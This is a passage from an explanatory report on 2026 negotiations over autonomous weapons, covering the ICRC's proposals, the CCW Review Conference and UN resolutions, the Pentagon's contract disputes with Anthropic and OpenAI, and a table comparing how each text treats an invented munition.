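The ICRC supported the July draft as a basis for negotiations, but not as a finished set of rules. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC objected that the draft did not ban weapons that target people and no longer restricted targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carried troops but is carrying passengers again by the time the weapon strikes.

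The ICRC proposed prohibiting weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", along with any whose target profile otherwise represents a person. The quoted wording resembles the 1997 treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The broader clause is an attempt to cover profiles such as that of a handheld radio, although a government could argue that such a profile represents the radio rather than the person carrying it.

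The ICRC's reasons in this paper differ from those it gave in 2021. It repeats its warning about unlawful killings and adds that police forces might use weapons that target people, that armed groups might acquire them, and that existing treaties do not adequately cover these dangers. The paper mentions ethical concerns only in general terms and does not use the dignity argument. Better sensors would weaken the warning about unlawful killings, but not the ethical reason the ICRC gave in 2021.

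Human Rights Watch also wanted the ban, but told the group that the ban could wait for negotiations. The adopted text restricts systems that cannot comply with the law of war, so a government can still argue that its own anti-personnel system complies.

### What the Review Conference and the General Assembly decided

By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, according to Human Rights Watch. Those 70 are a majority of the parties, but the convention works by consensus. Before the Review Conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel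 opposed the proposed approach.

Some delegations would not accept a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument, so the states compromised and agreed to "develop" one, according to a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group has until 2028 to finish. Anews quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the path to a binding instrument was still open.

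It is still unsettled whether the instrument will contain an ethical requirement. The conference's president described the task as clarifying which weapons states can prohibit under the law of war and which they can regulate instead. If the group keeps to that description, it would not prohibit a weapon that obeys the law but leaves no person deciding to use force. It might still regulate such a weapon, and it is free to propose limits that go beyond existing law. Russia had already told the states preparing the conference that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and that each state should decide the forms of human control.

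The General Assembly votes by majority, so a few governments cannot block its resolutions, but those resolutions do not bind states. Resolution 80/57 of 2025 called on the convention's members to complete the draft elements "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, reports that 156 states backed the text. In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a further resolution, whose call to negotiate had the support of 163 states, according to the ICRC. These calls show wide support for having rules but leave the content of human control to whoever drafts them.

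### "Any lawful use"

Suppliers can also limit weapons, by refusing to sell software for certain purposes. In February 2026 this led to a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Pentagon wanted contracts that permitted any lawful use, but Anthropic wanted to keep exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, meaning those that select and attack targets with no human in the loop.

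The department's spokesman said that it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but that it would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. This is a serious argument, because voters can hold an elected government accountable for its wars but not a company's directors. Anthropic answered that it need not supply a product for a purpose it considered unsafe. The talks failed, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

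OpenAI then reached its own agreement with the department and published some of the wording. The agreement allows use for all lawful purposes but bars the company's system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This limit depends entirely on other rules, so it could loosen if the department relaxed its policy. Directive 3000.09, the main department policy on the subject, requires appropriate levels of human judgement rather than human control as such, so it is unclear how much the clause prohibits beyond what the directive does. OpenAI also pointed to safeguards outside the clause, such as running its models only in the cloud and not on the weapons themselves.

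Anthropic's exception went further than the law, since it would have prevented uses that a military lawyer might approve, but it did not match the ICRC's ethical standard. In a public statement on 26 February, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical for national defence, but he refused to support them because present models were not reliable enough. On that reasoning, the objection would end once the models were reliable enough, as it would for the states that see the legal difficulties as technical. Someone who wants a person to decide on every killing would need a clause that did not depend on reliability.

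The dispute shows how a contract that permits any lawful use differs in practice from one that sets an additional limit. Under the first, the customer's lawyers decide what the software may do. The second prohibits some lawful attacks, and the parties have to agree on who interprets the limit when an officer wants an exception.

### The invented munition under each text

For the verdicts below, the 20-minute version has an operator who can abort, and the commander has just seen an enemy column enter open country. The 48-hour version has no operator and searches a desert with no civilians. The version that targets people matches the 20-minute version, except that its profile describes soldiers on foot. Both contract rows assume that the supplier's software selects the targets.

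| Text | Ethical element | 20 minutes, vehicles | 48 hours, vehicles | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles, 2019 | Mentioned as a guide for the talks | Allowed if lawful | Allowed if lawful, which states dispute | Allowed if lawful |
| ICRC proposals, 2021 | Yes | Allowed, within the limits | Excluded, for lack of supervision and probably for length | Banned |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | In name; the test is "appropriate" judgement | Allowed after senior review | Not excluded; reviewers decide | Not excluded; reviewers decide |
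| Geneva draft, December 2025 | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Allowed | Allowed if the commander can anticipate and limit the effects | Contrary to a recommended restriction to "military objects" |
| Geneva report, September 2026 | Dropped | Allowed | Allowed if lawful, which states dispute | Not banned as such |
| Review Conference and General Assembly, 2025–2026 | Left to later drafting | No rule yet | No rule yet | No rule yet |
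| OpenAI's published clause, 2026 | No | Follows department policy | Follows department policy | Follows department policy |
| Anthropic's exception, 2026 | No; the stated reason is reliability | Unclear, since the operator has only a veto | Refused | Unclear, since the operator has only a veto |
| The ethical test | Yes | Passes if the commander has a reason to attack this column | Fails | Passes only if the operator really decides about each man |
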